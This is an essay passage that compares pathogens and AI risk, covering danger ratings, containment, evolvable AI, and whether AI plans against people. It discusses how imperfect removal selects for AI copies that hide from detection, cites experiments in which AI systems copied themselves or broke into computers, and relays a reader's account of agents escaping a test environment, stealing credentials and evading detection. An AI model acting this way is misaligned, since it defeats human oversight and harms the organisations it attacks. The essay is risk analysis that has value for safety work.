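The definition would also make rankings change for the wrong reasons. The smallpox virus would have counted as more intelligent than a person who had never been exposed to it, but less intelligent than a neighbour who had survived it. When vaccination eradicated smallpox, humanity would have overtaken the virus in intelligence without any change in human brains. Similarly, if every company fixed the flaws in its computer systems, an AI system that could previously have taken them over would count as less intelligent, even though the AI system itself had not changed.

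Someone who wants to keep a link between intelligence and power can reply that intelligence requires more than one kind of success. Legg and Hutter define it as success in a wide range of environments. Smallpox succeeds only in human bodies and Deep Blue only at chess, so both would get low scores.

This reply works for smallpox, but bacteria as a group live in soil, the deep sea, hot springs and our intestines. If success means surviving and multiplying, they succeed in more environments than people do. We could answer that each strain lives in only some of these places, so bacteria are more like a large team of specialists than one generalist. Or we could answer that intelligence requires using information to reach goals, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, and that most of what lets a bacterium live in a hot spring is heat-resistant chemistry. Both answers are reasonable, but they rank people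 above bacteria by adding conditions about how success is achieved and who achieves it, which aren't part of power itself.

### Rating unlike AI systems by a shared harm

Danger ratings suggest a more modest use of the analogy:

1. Health authorities can rate a virus and a fungus together because both can harm the same victim under stated conditions.
2. Two very different AI systems can also harm the same victim under stated conditions.
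3. Therefore, people can rate the two AI systems together.

The critical feature is that the rating depends only on effects, not on what produces them. The argument passes Bartha's test wherever someone can specify the harm and measure each system's contribution to it.

Suppose testers want to know how much two AI systems help people break into a computer network. They have teams of amateurs and experts attack the same practice network and count how many teams in a hundred succeed. The figures are invented.

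| Users | Without AI | With system A | With system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Experts | 60 | 62 | 80 |

Suppose system A adds 20 successes among amateurs and system B adds 5, while among experts A adds 2 and B adds 20. Which system is more dangerous depends on who uses it, much as which of two microbes is more dangerous can depend on the host. Once we specify the users, the comparison has a definite answer, and we don't need to know which system is more intelligent to find it.

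AI developers already use ratings of this kind. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced AI safety levels, "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy defines a series of capability thresholds, with stricter precautions at each higher level. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the October 2024 version, says that models at the time needed second-level precautions. The third level was for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out AI research autonomously.

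These two capabilities fit the analogy to different degrees. Helping someone make a weapon is close to directly harming a victim. Autonomous research harms nobody by itself, but it matters because it might lead to systems that harm people. It is more like a flu virus's ability to spread between people, which the CDC's tool scores separately from how much damage the virus would do.

WHO dropped its fixed risk groups for pathogens because the danger depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. Fixed levels for AI models seem to have the same problem, because a model that answers questions in a chat window poses different risks from the same model with a harness that lets it run programs and spend money. Bengio says that a technology's risk depends on its power, its autonomy and how many people can use it. Far more people can download software than can get hold of nuclear material.

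Pathogen ratings and AI ratings are also based on different evidence. Doctors have seen what Ebola does to people, while the catastrophes that AI developers worry about haven't happened. The CDC's scores for animal flu viruses are a closer comparison, because they rate the risk of pandemics that haven't happened and so are also hard to check.

A rating also doesn't settle what anyone has to do about it, because a developer's obligations can change while its model's capabilities stay the same. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were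 inadequate. Anthropic's page on the policy lists a version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026.

A danger rating also does not rank systems by intelligence. Two models could need the same precautions even if one were far better at mathematics, languages and law, as long as those abilities did not bring it closer to the threshold for stricter ones.

### Containing pathogens and containing AI

Some people find pathogens reassuring, because we have learned to live with them:

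1. Pathogens are dangerous, and people can contain them.
2. AI systems are dangerous too.
3. Therefore, people can contain AI systems.

As it stands, this argument fails Bartha's test. The only feature it mentions is danger, which alone doesn't explain why we contain pathogens. We need to know why containment works for pathogens and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

David Manheim, who works on both kinds of risk, lists the relevant differences in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. One is what each can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time, and have been studied extensively. An AI system could also attack computers, courts, elections, power supplies and financial markets. Few of these were built to withstand such an attack, and many are poorly understood.

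Manheim also compares protections against pathogens with those against AI. Laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, an international treaty bans biological weapons, and governments can redirect large health budgets in a pandemic. He estimated that at most a few thousand people then worked on managing AI risks, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and most of their methods were theoretical.

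Manheim's last comparison is about standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom, and laboratory workers generally follow safety rules because the rules protect them too. He found nothing similar for AI, though this has partly changed because the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

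Some of these differences matter less than others because they are easier to change. Governments could spend more on AI safety and pass stricter laws, so a lack of money or rules shows only that people aren't ready to contain AI now. The number of things an AI system could attack is harder to reduce because it grows as people connect more of their lives to computers.

Readers of Manheim's post questioned some of his claims about biology. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood, since they would need laboratory tests and then trials to find out whether a new vaccine might make the immune system attack the body. Manheim replied that biology is still far ahead, because its researchers know which tests would give the answer, even if the tests are expensive. He thinks nobody can yet verify that an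 AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment is a weak check on later misuse.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. He and Manheim are very similar if the subject is anatomy and probably quite different if it is films, so the question of whether they are more alike than unlike has no sensible answer. Byrnes argued that a difference matters only if it undermines a particular point. Manheim accepted some narrow comparisons, such as using COVID-19 to show why we should act early when something grows exponentially, but worried about sweeping ones, such as the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

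Byrnes is right about the general question, and Bartha's test supports him. But Manheim's list is very useful for rebutting the claim that we can contain AI because we can contain pathogens, since most of its items are reasons why containing pathogens works.

The first premise is also only partly true. People contain pathogens fairly well in laboratories but much less well outside them. Smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated, and COVID-19 spread around the world within months. If the analogy held, it would suggest that containing a dangerous system is much easier than getting rid of it once it has escaped.

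### Evolvable AI

Pathogens are hard to eliminate partly because they evolve. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems may soon evolve too. They define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires that systems make copies of themselves, that the copies inherit traits with some variation, and that some traits help systems make more copies.

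They distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems are good and which get copied, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes more common whether or not people want it to. In experiments with simple digital organisms, evolution of the ecosystem kind has repeatedly produced cheats and parasites.

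In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Müller and his co-authors, who call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think the point at which an AI system becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more, and that evolving systems could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence.

Their main argument from pathogens is that imperfect attempts to control an evolving AI system would favor whichever versions escaped control. Antibiotics similarly kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

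A calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them can hide from the software that removes them. In each round, the software deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. The survivors then multiply back to a million, and each new copy is the same type as its parent.

| Rounds of deletion | Share of copies that can hide |
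|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99% |

The first round looks like a great success, because it removes nearly all the copies. By the third, the software is almost useless.

This argument does well on Bartha's test. Inherited variation and incomplete removal together produce resistance, whether the things being copied are made of protein or code. Boudry accepts this but disputes whether AI systems copy themselves with inherited variation outside human control.

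### Domesticated or feral

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, had earlier compared dangerous AI agents to an invasive species in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry, Hendrycks thinks competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that today's AI systems are more like domestic animals. Companies, customers and regulators all want obedient, helpful systems, so people choose to keep and develop those.

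Müller and his co-authors found this less reassuring. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or seed size, which don't affect how easy the organisms are to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which would help a system escape control.

Boudry answers that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. This is also an argument by analogy, and it isn't a strong one. A chess program is easy to control because it can only choose chess moves, while an AI agent that writes software and uses the internet isn't limited in that way.

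Boudry is more convincing about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own program and keeps the better versions. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution, but Boudry points out that its versions survive by doing well on coding tests chosen by people. That makes it a breeder scenario, even though no person writes the changes.

People could still release such systems carelessly or on purpose, and Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild. He doubts that this would end in disaster, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Defenders have also fought computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic defeat.

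Parasites usually spare their host species because they need living hosts, and infections become rarer as hosts become scarce. But a self-copying AI system would need computers and electricity, and would depend on people only for as long as people supplied them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes AI and humanity as sharing resources, and warns that an efficient replicator would eventually take some that we need to survive. On that description, AI is more like a competitor than a parasite, and competitors do drive each other to extinction. Boudry mentions that our ancestors exterminated several species of large animals, but replies that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for us. That is a good answer if the domesticated ones are at least as capable and keep working for us.

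*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeding itself could go wrong. People can test a complex AI system only by watching how it behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A thousand tests would have about a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They admit that this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution, but think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

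Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that people may be unable to look inside these systems, but notes that dog breeders managed well enough without knowing anything about genes. But no single dog could do as much damage as the kind of failure Müller and his co-authors have in mind. Both sides want to ban the release of self-copying AI agents, so they disagree mainly about how near the danger is.

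Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to find out. They think assessors should ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They would check for five properties:

- The system can make new copies or instances of itself.
- The copies inherit things such as prompts, memories, tools or code.
- Something varies what they inherit, for example rewriting or further training.
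- Some versions do better than others, whether at earning rewards, attracting users or avoiding controls.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

These properties belong to the whole system, including its harness. A language model that runs only when someone asks it a question may have none of them, while an agent built on the same model could have all five. Rana and Singh also suggest setting firm limits, such as forbidding a system to acquire cloud computers on its own, and recording each version's ancestry.

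A rating like this would not closely match intelligence. Some computer viruses copy themselves across networks and change their own code to avoid detection. Although most of these changes only disguise the viruses, they might still rate higher for evolvability than a language model that can prove theorems but can't copy itself.

### Planning against people

We can't learn from pathogens whether an AI system would plan to harm people, because pathogens don't plan. Bacteria don't find out which drug a hospital will use next week, or wait to cause harm until doctors stop monitoring them. The precautions in a microbiology laboratory work partly because the microbes are unaware of them.

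Boudry doubts that AI systems would plan against us either. In his view, people confuse two meanings of "goal". An evolved animal has lasting drives, including a drive to survive, because its ancestors had to compete, whereas a program has narrow targets that people gave it and does nothing when nobody is using it. He makes the same argument about deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread because the mimicry fools birds. A language model gains nothing by writing something false, and may only be imitating people in its training data.

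Others think this underestimates AI. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, defends describing AI systems as having drives because doing so helps predict what they will do. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule that we should attribute preferences to a system only when that helps us predict its behavior. Bengio points out that many AI systems already have goals, which their makers specify through rewards, and that people can easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps.

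A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, the agents stole credentials, kept moving their control system between public services over a weekend, and used many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, all without human help. The reader argues that an AI system can do such things without malice if it is very good at pursuing whatever it is optimizing.

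A virus has no malice either, but it evades our defences because its ancestors happened to survive them, whereas these agents, if the reader is right, found ways to avoid detection during the attack itself. Boudry can fairly say that the agents lacked the lasting drives of an evolved animal. Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack, and its staff could not have worked out what the agents were trying to do by understanding pathogens better.
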